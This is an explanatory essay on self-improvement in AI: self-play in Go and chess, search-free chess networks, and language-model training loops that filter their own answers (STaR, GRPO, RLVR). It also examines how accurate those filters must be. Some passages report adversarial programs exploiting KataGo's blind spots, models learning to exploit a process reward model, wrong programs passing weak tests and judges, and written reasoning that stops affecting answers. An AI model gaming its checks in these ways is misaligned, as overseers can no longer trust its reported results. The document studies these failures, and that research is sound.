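The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted 54 per cent of professional moves, against 49 per cent for the self-taught network, yet the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later abandoned some of them for new ones. But it became very strong before it learned *ladders*, long zigzag captures that human beginners learn early.

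AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, with almost no changes between games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 800 simulations per move in training. In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games, then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. In shogi, after 12 hours and 24 million games, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. These short training times relied on 5,000 specialised chips that generated games in parallel.

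AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its better-guided search made up for the nearly 900-fold difference in speed. Stockfish has since regained the lead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating in April 2026 as 3,652, against 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero. But Stockfish now also uses a neural network, which learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish. This is a form of search followed by learning that started from human chess knowledge.

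### Chess without search

Premise 2 is that training keeps what search finds. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this directly in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) by separating the learning from the rest of the loop. They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the evaluations.

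To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching the opponent's replies. Memorisation can't explain its strength, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The researchers compared their largest network, which has 270 million parameters, with its teacher and two programs that had learned by self-play.

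| Player | Tournament Elo | Chess puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy output only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy output only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value output only | 2418 | 95.9% |
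| Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

The student solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. But it finished 412 points below its teacher, so it would score only about 9 per cent in games between the two. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling its size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether still larger networks would close the gap.

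Their most quoted result is a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs the rating was 2299. They suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost positions sooner, because ratings are hard to compare between the two groups of players, and because programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When several moves all looked completely winning, the network sometimes wavered between them, so the program used Stockfish to choose the move in those positions.

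Later networks play better. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy output. Unlike the network in the Stockfish experiment, BT4 was trained through self-play with search. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a related network with 240 million parameters found the only move that saved a draw, which was to build a fortress (a defensive position that the opponent can't break into), and correctly judged the position as drawn.

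So premise 2 largely holds in chess. A network can absorb most of the benefit of a search and apply it to new positions, but a search still plays better than the network that learned from it. The Stockfish experiment covers only one round, however, and a network that copies a fixed teacher is unlikely to play much better than that teacher.

### What the method depends on

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but it had other advantages that most tasks don't offer, including a perfect simulator. It knew the rules of Go, so every position in its search tree could occur in a real game. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of how a game works and used it to plan. It matched AlphaZero's strength in board games, but it needed real games to correct its model. If a learned model has mistakes, search can find plans that work only because of them. Nobody has anything close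 to an exact simulator for tasks such as running a company.

Go also has an unambiguous result, but only under a formal scoring rule. People usually end a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones are as good as captured. Programs instead use *Tromp-Taylor* scoring, which counts every stone still on the board, as *Eric Jang* explains. The two methods can give different winners. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, a strong open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero did, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their opponent left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. When KataGo played without search, it often passed as if it had already won. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and the hopeless stones cancelled enough of KataGo's territory for the opponent to win.

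This trick won 99.9 per cent of games after 0.13 per cent as much training computation as KataGo. The computer could determine the winner of those games with certainty. But if a person or another model has to judge the result, any consistent error goes into the value target, and the search then looks for positions that the judge overrates.

Search also works well in board games because each turn offers relatively few moves. Go has at most 362, and a typical chess position has about 30, so hundreds of simulations can cover every plausible move and still explore the best few deeply. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and one token rarely determines whether an answer is right. The same number of simulations would be spread too thinly across tokens, which is one reason the language-model methods in the next section mostly select whole answers.

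Self-play always provides the evenly matched opponent that Shulman thought a learner needs. Wang and colleagues didn't have this advantage when they trained programs from random weights to play against KataGo. They had to start each program against an early version of KataGo and make KataGo harder to beat whenever the program began to win often enough, first with stronger versions and then with more search.

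Playing against an equal opponent helps a program learn only if the goal is to beat that opponent. When the goal is to cooperate with people, a program can become excellent at playing with copies of itself and still be a bad partner for people. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In theory, the second player should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they find insulting. The paper also considers self-play in which one side sets problems and the other solves them. If the setter has enough freedom, it may find a single strategy that always wins, and further play then produces little learning.

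Even in competitive games, a player that trains against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it would learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. *GARIP* (2026) measured this by freezing a self-taught player and training a new opponent to beat it. In one game, the new opponent's win rate fell from 52 to 28 per cent as self-play continued, so the player became harder to exploit. In Connect Four, the win rate stayed at 79 per cent. The paper found that training against a running average of past versions helped in the games where ordinary self-play cycled.

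### Blind spots in superhuman programs

An opponent that is a copy of the player shares its weaknesses. After KataGo was found to have a weakness for passing too early, Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this and trained a new opponent. The new opponent learned to make KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, and then to surround and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

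The attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. With 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacking program had used about 14 per cent as much training computation as KataGo, and amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and used the same strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

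Search failed to fix this, probably because it relied on the same mistaken network. Silver and colleagues argued that tree search works well partly because it averages over many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel. But if the network overrates the safety of every ring-shaped group, nearly every evaluation in that part of the tree is wrong in the same direction, and averaging doesn't help. The search has to reach the capture itself to get a correct value, and the network's evaluations do little to direct it there.

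Self-play wouldn't correct the error either if neither side knows how to attack the ring. The players would then rarely capture one, and the value target would still score such groups as safe.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to supply the missing experience by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attack soon stopped working. But when Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program further, it won 47 per cent of games against the updated KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

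Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which had by then been running for over a year. A new version of the ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 simulations. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the research, the win rate fell to 27 per cent with 65,536 simulations, so the defence had made some difference. KataGo's developers then added positions from this attack to the training. Another variant won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even with 65,536 simulations.

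For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. The new program played at a professional level but lost to the same kind of attack, so the original network design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think the remaining cause is probably self-play, because playing only against an identical opponent does little to encourage exploration.

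Despite these failures, KataGo remains far stronger than any person in ordinary games, and its blind spots may not be permanent. Attacks on the defended networks generally need more computation for each percentage point of win rate, and Wang and colleagues thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much computation to be practical. They also suggested training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

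But the results limit what a forecaster can infer from a superhuman rating. The rating measures how well a program does in the situations its opponents produce, and in self-play those opponents play much as it does. The resulting gaps in skill should have been easy to avoid in Go, since its rules are exact, every game is a contest, and the programs were far stronger than people. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, and its variants look much the same to a person, but KataGo still lost to new variants after training on many examples.

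## Language models, where whole answers are selected and learned

AlphaGo Zero's search produced a better target for every position, while most language model training relies on a cruder signal, a pass or fail for each complete answer.

### What one round does to the probabilities

Suppose a model makes N attempts at one problem. Call its probability of writing a particular answer old(y), and let r(y) be 1 if that answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The answer turns up about N × old(y) times, and the filter keeps N × old(y) × r(y) of those. Across all answers it keeps about N × p attempts, because the success rate p is the total probability of the answers that pass. Dividing one by the other gives each answer's share of the training data. A model that fitted this data perfectly would give each answer a probability equal to its share:

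new(y) = old(y) × r(y) / p

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule, up to the constant 1/p, from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method.

For example, suppose only two answers pass, with probabilities of 0.015 and 0.005, so p is 0.02. The update multiplies both by 50, to 0.75 and 0.25, and the probability of every other answer drops to zero. The first is still three times as likely as the second, even if the second is more elegant, because the check only separates passing answers from failing ones. The probability of a wrong answer that passed the check would be multiplied by the same factor.

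If every attempt at a problem fails, the filter keeps nothing and the problem contributes nothing to training. This can easily happen when p is small but not zero and the attempts are few.

After one perfect update on a problem the model can solve, its success rate on that problem is 1, so a second round would divide by 1 and change nothing. Later rounds can therefore help only if training on the solved problems also raises the success rate on others. The formula treats each problem separately, so it can't be used to predict whether this will happen. That depends on how the network generalises, since it uses the same weights for every problem. A fixed list of mathematics problems runs out, whereas self-play in Go keeps producing new positions to learn from.

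### Keeping the right answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of this loop for language models in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model until its scores stopped rising.

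Their experiment on addition shows the kind of generalisation the loop depends on. At first, GPT-J got less than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. It then improved in stages, generally doing badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Practice on short sums presumably raised the success rate on longer ones until a few correct answers began to pass the check.

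Eventually the model stopped solving new training problems, because the ones it failed provided no direct training signal. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint, asked it for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had received no hint. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums reached 32 per cent after one round. The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of word problems at primary-school level.

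| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, shown worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, trained on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, training with hints nearly matched GPT-3's score of 73.0 per cent, although GPT-3 was about 30 times larger and had trained on the answers alone. But hints require someone to know the answer already, so they can't extend the loop to unsolved problems. In early tests, Singh and colleagues also found that hints produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, so they relied on repeated attempts instead.

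Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2, a family of Google models. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 attempts at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data, and trained the base model on them, starting afresh each round.

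The larger model's score on unseen MATH problems reached 41.0 per cent after the second round and 41.9 per cent after the third. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the score. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising roughly linearly on both sets, but little of the improvement from extra rounds carried over to new problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would also explain why the results were worse on APPS, the smaller set.

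To test whether repetition helped, Singh and colleagues ran a single round on MATH with three times as many attempts per problem. The resulting model scored 40.3 per cent, 1.6 points less than the model from three ordinary rounds. This supports premise 4, that the gain repeats, but only weakly, because the difference is small, three rounds are few, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their experiments and measure the random variation.

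Their results are better evidence for premise 2, that training keeps the gain. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tried, and it showed no major loss on 23 unrelated tasks. The model also learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, even when both sets had one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so problems. They suggest this is because its own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

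### Learning from failed attempts

All of these methods discard failed attempts. A later variant, V-STaR, used them to train a verifier, which then chose among the model's answers. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved test accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses failed attempts to change the model itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large run in detail. The company started from a base model and trained it into one called R1-Zero, using mathematics, programming and similar questions with checkable answers. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and a program scored each one for its final answer and its format. The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), then compared each score with the rest of the group:

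advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, ignoring format, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
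| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

When 15 of 16 attempts at a question succeed, a method that discards failures trains the model on 15 examples of what it already does. GRPO also uses the one failure, and gives it as much weight as the 15 successes combined. But lowering the probability of a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one, and the model still learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail.

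GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model, so training takes many small rounds instead of a few large ones. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and made 16 updates from them before generating more. Its 10,400 updates therefore took about 650 rounds and 5.3 million attempts.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this run. Its attempts became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model built with the same method, solved about 75 per cent of AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so memorised answers can't explain the improvement. This is much stronger evidence for premise 4 than three rounds on MATH. Researchers still dispute whether such training creates new ability or brings out what the base model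 already had.

The run also had drawbacks. On a test of following instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6 per cent, down from 58.6 for the base model, and it sometimes mixed languages within one answer. DeepSeek therefore built the finished model in several stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a round of reinforcement learning, then a stage that resembles the older method, then another round of reinforcement learning. In the middle stage, the company kept the best of the model's own answers, added other material, and trained on about 800,000 examples. The finished model scored 83.3 per cent on the same test.

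The starting model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's early experiments with two smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their attempts got longer. DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, but 72.6 per cent when it was instead simply trained on examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, so it could learn much better reasoning than its own search had found.

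### Is reinforcement learning better than filtering?

DeepSeek's results don't show how much of the improvement came from using failures. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 2 models with either expert iteration, keeping the distinct correct answers from 96 attempts at each problem, or *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). GRPO is a simplified descendant of PPO. PPO trains the network to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the average score of a group. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy when it answers each question once. SVAMP is another set of word problems.

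| Test and starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, after training on human solutions | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, without that training | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, without that training | 5% | 69% | 51% |

Expert iteration did best in most cases, and PPO was slightly ahead in one. Havrilla and colleagues point out that written reasoning involves no outside chance events, which suits methods that copy successes. They also found that the models explored little. When a model had already trained on human solutions, expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds. With 96 attempts per question, most models of the same size solved a similar share of the problems, however they had been trained. Later work is more favourable to exploration. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models trained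 to act over several steps consistently beat their base models, even with many attempts.

RLVR is now a standard part of training language models, according to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026). Companies publish only some of the details. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Kwai trains a programming model on groups of attempts at tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments where the model can run code. Many attempts begin identically, and Kwai's software processes each shared beginning only once, which makes training up to 6.2 times as fast. Kwai calls this "Tree Training", although it involves no tree search.

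### Which step made the difference

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, illustrates in *Eric Jang* how little information this provides. Two equally good Go programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 because it found a better move than usual in a single game. If training then reinforces every move the winners made, only one of the 30,000 moves in those games provides a useful signal.

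A rough calculation can treat each of the other moves as a random push on the weights, as strong as the useful push and equally likely to help or hurt. Most of these pushes cancel, but the remainder is typically about √30,000, or 173, times as strong as the useful push. If better moves keep turning up at the same rate, the total useful push grows in proportion to the number of games, while the random remainder grows only with the square root of that number, so the two become equal after about 3 million games. Jang also thinks that this kind of training can work with millions of games.

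Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, corrects for how hard a question is but doesn't identify the important step in an answer. One remedy is a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step. DeepSeek tried this and found that it was hard to define a step, hard to tell whether a step was correct, and inevitable that the model being trained would learn to exploit the reward model.

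Another remedy is to finish a partial answer many times and count how often the result is correct. If 60 per cent of continuations from the end of step three succeed, but only 10 per cent from the end of step four do, step four is probably a mistake. This takes a lot of computation, because 16 continuations from each step of a 50-step answer add up to 800. Havrilla and colleagues used this approach to label steps good or bad, and trained models to write steps with the good label. These models did slightly worse than those trained by expert iteration, and often wrote valid steps even when given the bad label. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution also slightly hurt performance, probably because it discouraged other valid routes.

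### Why tree search has not carried over easily

Monte Carlo tree search avoids much of this problem in Go, but it depends on returning to the same moves many times, because a move's exploration bonus shrinks with each visit. Jang points out that a language model will probably never write the same next thought twice. The search then visits each branch at most once, so the bonus can't distinguish a line of reasoning the search has explored thoroughly from one it has barely tried. A search could easily spend most of its effort on the same idea in different words.

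Partial answers are also hard to evaluate. AlphaGo Zero's network could learn to evaluate nearly finished games first and then work back to earlier positions. But an unfinished proof might be one line from completion or headed for a dead end, and you can't tell which from the number of lines already written.

DeepSeek ran into both difficulties. It had a model write its answers in marked steps, used a trained value model to guide a tree search over those steps, and then trained both models on the results. It limited the number of continuations from each point to keep the tree manageable, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step, and DeepSeek couldn't train one precise enough to keep the loop improving. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that tree search can improve answers with a value model trained in advance, and that these failures don't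 prove the approach unworkable.

Researchers have since tried to adapt tree search to language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds it into RLVR because the gains from ordinary training tend to level off after thousands of updates, which the paper attributes to too little exploration. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that branch only where the model is uncertain about the next token. If six of eight continuations succeed from one branch and one of eight from the other, the difference shows which choice was better, without a separate judge. One of these methods, TreePO, also reuses the computation for shared beginnings, which cuts the compute needed to generate attempts by up to 43 per cent. The survey considers tree search during training a largely open area.

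Training language models with tree search has had mixed results so far. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it may do only modestly better than methods like GRPO, and cites a finding that TreePO performs about as well as those methods. The paper's method replaces the visit count with a learned estimate of how often the search has tried similar reasoning, even if worded differently. It outperformed other forms of tree search on mathematics with software tools and on search tasks. Jang thinks that looking ahead may return in some form, and that it suits mathematics, where one can back up and compare routes, better than a business negotiation.

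Language models have also learned to do some of this searching within a single answer. By the end of its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, enough to try an approach, abandon it and start another. Training didn't require a search tree or a value estimate for the abandoned approach, because the check covered only the final answer. But the longer an attempt is, the harder it is to tell from a single pass or fail which steps were worth learning.

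## How accurate the filter must be

The methods in the previous section treat every answer that passes the check as correct. This assumption is nearly true for mathematics problems with known final answers, but much less true for most other work. The filter's mistakes limit what the loop can learn from hard problems, although the essayist Gwern Branwen considers the filter secondary, a view discussed in the next section.

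### How many of the kept answers are right

Suppose a model makes N attempts at a problem with success rate p. The filter accepts a share a of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so f is the false acceptance rate. It keeps N × p × a right answers and N × (1 − p) × f wrong ones. Dividing the right answers by the total gives

share of kept answers that are right = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

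A filter that accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones will keep mostly wrong answers if right ones are rare. If 1 per cent of attempts are right, 10,000 attempts contain about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The filter keeps 95 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 16 per cent of what it keeps is right. If 0.01 per cent of attempts are right, 10,000 attempts contain about one right answer, and the filter keeps about 500 wrong ones alongside it.

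| Success rate (p) | Kept answers that are right, if f is 5% | Kept answers that are right, if f is 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 49% |

Harder problems need stricter filters. When the success rate p is small, about half of the kept answers are wrong once f, the share of wrong answers the filter accepts, is as large as p. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the filter could accept only about one wrong answer in 200,000 if 95 per cent of the kept answers are to be right. Rejecting right answers does much less harm, unless the filter always rejects the same kind of solution. A filter that rejects half of the right answers roughly doubles the number of attempts needed.

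An average over many problems can hide how often the kept answers to hard problems are wrong. Suppose the model solves half of its training problems 50 per cent of the time and the other half 0.01 per cent of the time. With the 5 per cent filter, 86 per cent of all the kept answers are right, but nearly all of those are to problems the model could already solve. On the hard half, 99.8 per cent of the training data is wrong.

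### Random mistakes and repeated ones

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (a / f)

The filter that passes 95 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 19. A second filter with the same rates, if its mistakes were independent of the first's, would multiply the odds by 19 again, raising the share of correct answers among those that pass from 16 to 78 per cent. Running the same tests on a program twice would not help, because a wrong program that passed once will pass again.

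This difference matters even more over several rounds. Under the update rule in the previous section, a model that copied its training data perfectly would give right answers as often as they appear in that data. The table shows such a model's success rate on one problem, starting from 1 per cent.

| | Success rate, if the filter's mistakes are random | Success rate, if the same answers always pass |
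| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 16% | 16% |
| After two rounds | 78% | 16% |
| After three rounds | 99% | 16% |

If the mistakes are random, even a mediocre filter is good enough, given enough rounds. If the same wrong answers always pass, the loop stops improving the model after one round, because the model then gives only answers that the filter accepts. Its pass rate rises from 6 per cent to 100 per cent, yet 84 per cent of its answers are still wrong. The false acceptance rate also rises from 5 per cent to 100 per cent with the same filter, because the rate depends on which wrong answers the model gives, and training favours the ones that pass.

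### Four kinds of filter

Chen, Wang and Qu rank the usual filters in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers. The most reliable filters cover the fewest tasks.

| Filter | What gets past it | What it can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | No invalid proof, if the checker works correctly | Proofs written in a formal language |
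| Program tests and other automatic trials | Errors that the tests don't exercise | Programs and other things a computer can run |
| Trained judge | Errors the judge doesn't recognise, and tricks that exploit it | Almost any written answer |
| The model's own confidence, or agreement among its attempts | Mistakes the model makes confidently or often | Almost any answer |

According to the survey, systems have improved themselves most where they used filters near the top of this ranking, though this is a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". A proof checker's false acceptance rate is practically zero, so even one success in a billion attempts would give clean training data. Formal proof has its own difficulties, such as stating the right theorem, which a later section covers.

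Trained judges are far less strict. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a finding that language models used as judges agree with people about 80 per cent of the time, but favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A judge that accepted 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 4. If 1 per cent of the original answers were right, about 4 per cent of the kept answers would be right.

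A model's own confidence can be an even weaker filter. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its single best guess was within 1 per cent of the truth on 20.2 per cent of test problems. When the model produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate on 60.4 per cent of problems, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate on only 19.2 per cent.

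### What imperfect tests allow

Program tests are probably the most important filter for language models, since programming is where companies can check work on a large scale. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often wrong programs pass such tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. As the filter, they used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They counted a program as right only if it also passed the many more tests in extended versions of both sets.

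One task asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also converted every number to a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other wrong programs failed on an empty list or were far too slow on large inputs.

Drawing attempts until one passes the filter can't make the passing program more likely to be correct. That program is a random draw from all the programs that would pass, so its chance of being correct is the share of those programs that are correct. More computation only makes it more likely that some program passes. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. A model below a certain level of ability could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts it made.

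They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When a right program gained one point and a wrong one that passed lost four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. Easy tasks yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

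Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have removed much of it. But people wrote the original tests, and a loop that runs on millions of tasks would probably need models to write its tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open whether model-written tests would make the problem worse. They expect imperfect filters to limit training as well, because wrong programs that pass the tests end up in the training data.

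### Errors that a judge cannot see

A trained judge also has to improve as the model it judges improves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using school mathematics problems whose answers they hid from the judge. GPT-4o mini, as the judge, accepted 12 per cent of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 per cent of those from a model with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the three largest models they tested.

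This is compatible with the finding that weaker models get more wrong programs past the tests, because the two studies measured different things. Rajput and colleagues measured f, the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing answers that are wrong, which also depends on p. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more convincing. With invented success rates of 30 per cent for the small model and 90 per cent for the larger one, and a judge that accepts 95 per cent of right answers, 77 per cent of the small model's accepted answers would be right, compared with 94 per cent of the larger model's. The loop is in danger on problems that are hard even for the larger model. If that model succeeded only 1 per cent of the time and the judge still accepted 55 per cent of its wrong answers, fewer than 2 per cent of the accepted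 answers would be right.

A stronger judge accepts fewer wrong answers, but it can also reject correct ones. On harder mathematics problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with either of two stronger models cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42 per cent to between 5 and 9 per cent. One of the stronger judges rejected 46 per cent of all answers, although only 39 per cent were wrong, so some of the answers it rejected were correct. Losing these is worthwhile if the loop can make extra attempts.

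Rajput and colleagues also ran a training loop with a 7-billion-parameter model. Users would receive the answers that the judge accepted, and a stronger model would replace the rest. The small model then trained on the replacements. According to the judge's verdicts, about 3 per cent of the delivered answers were wrong throughout the run. The true figure ranged from 14 to 32 per cent, and the training made the small model worse. The exact course of this single run may not repeat, but the gap is too large to be an accident. It could have been found only by checking answers without relying on the judge.

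In a computer simulation where training did help, the share of wrong answers delivered fell from 33 to 25 per cent and then stopped falling, because the loop never corrected errors that the judge accepted. When the simulated model also trained on its own accepted answers, the share stopped falling at 30 per cent. Using four judges with unrelated blind spots reduced the share to 14 per cent. Such judges may be hard to find in practice, because language models learn from much of the same text.

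### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A filter that checks answers perfectly can still let bad reasoning through. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a solution that calculates 9 × 5 as 50 but still ends with the right answer, 45. Training on that solution would teach the mistake along with the answer.

Zhang trained a 4-billion-parameter model for five rounds on 7,473 school mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. The strictest filter required the right answer, then used software to recompute the arithmetic, look for numbers that contradicted earlier steps, and reject impossible results such as a negative number of people. It threw out 34 per cent of the solutions that had the right answer.

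| What the filter kept | Before training | Best round | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random solution per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Solutions with the most common answer | 80.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Solutions with the right answer | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Solutions with the right answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Only the model trained on checked reasoning was still improving in the fifth round. Its score on a harder set of problems that it hadn't trained on also rose from 45.5 to 51.2 per cent, while the model trained on right answers alone ended at 46.2. This supports premise 4, that the gain repeats, but the evidence comes from one small model, and recomputing sums is much easier than checking an argument.

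Using the majority vote worked almost as well as using the known answers, probably because the model already solved about four in five of the problems. The most common answer would often be wrong on problems the model usually got wrong.

Rewarding only the answer can also make the written reasoning less relevant to it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut the reasoning short at various points and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks in their main experiment, the reasoning mattered less after training. On 18 tasks it ended up having almost no effect, so the model had effectively settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. Accuracy often improved anyway. Training first on some good worked examples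 made the reasoning matter more, as did an extra reward for reasoning that affects the answer.

### Training without a filter

Without a filter, a equals f, and the odds don't change. A model that trained on all its own attempts would gain nothing on average. It would also lose something, because a finite sample never matches the model's probabilities exactly.

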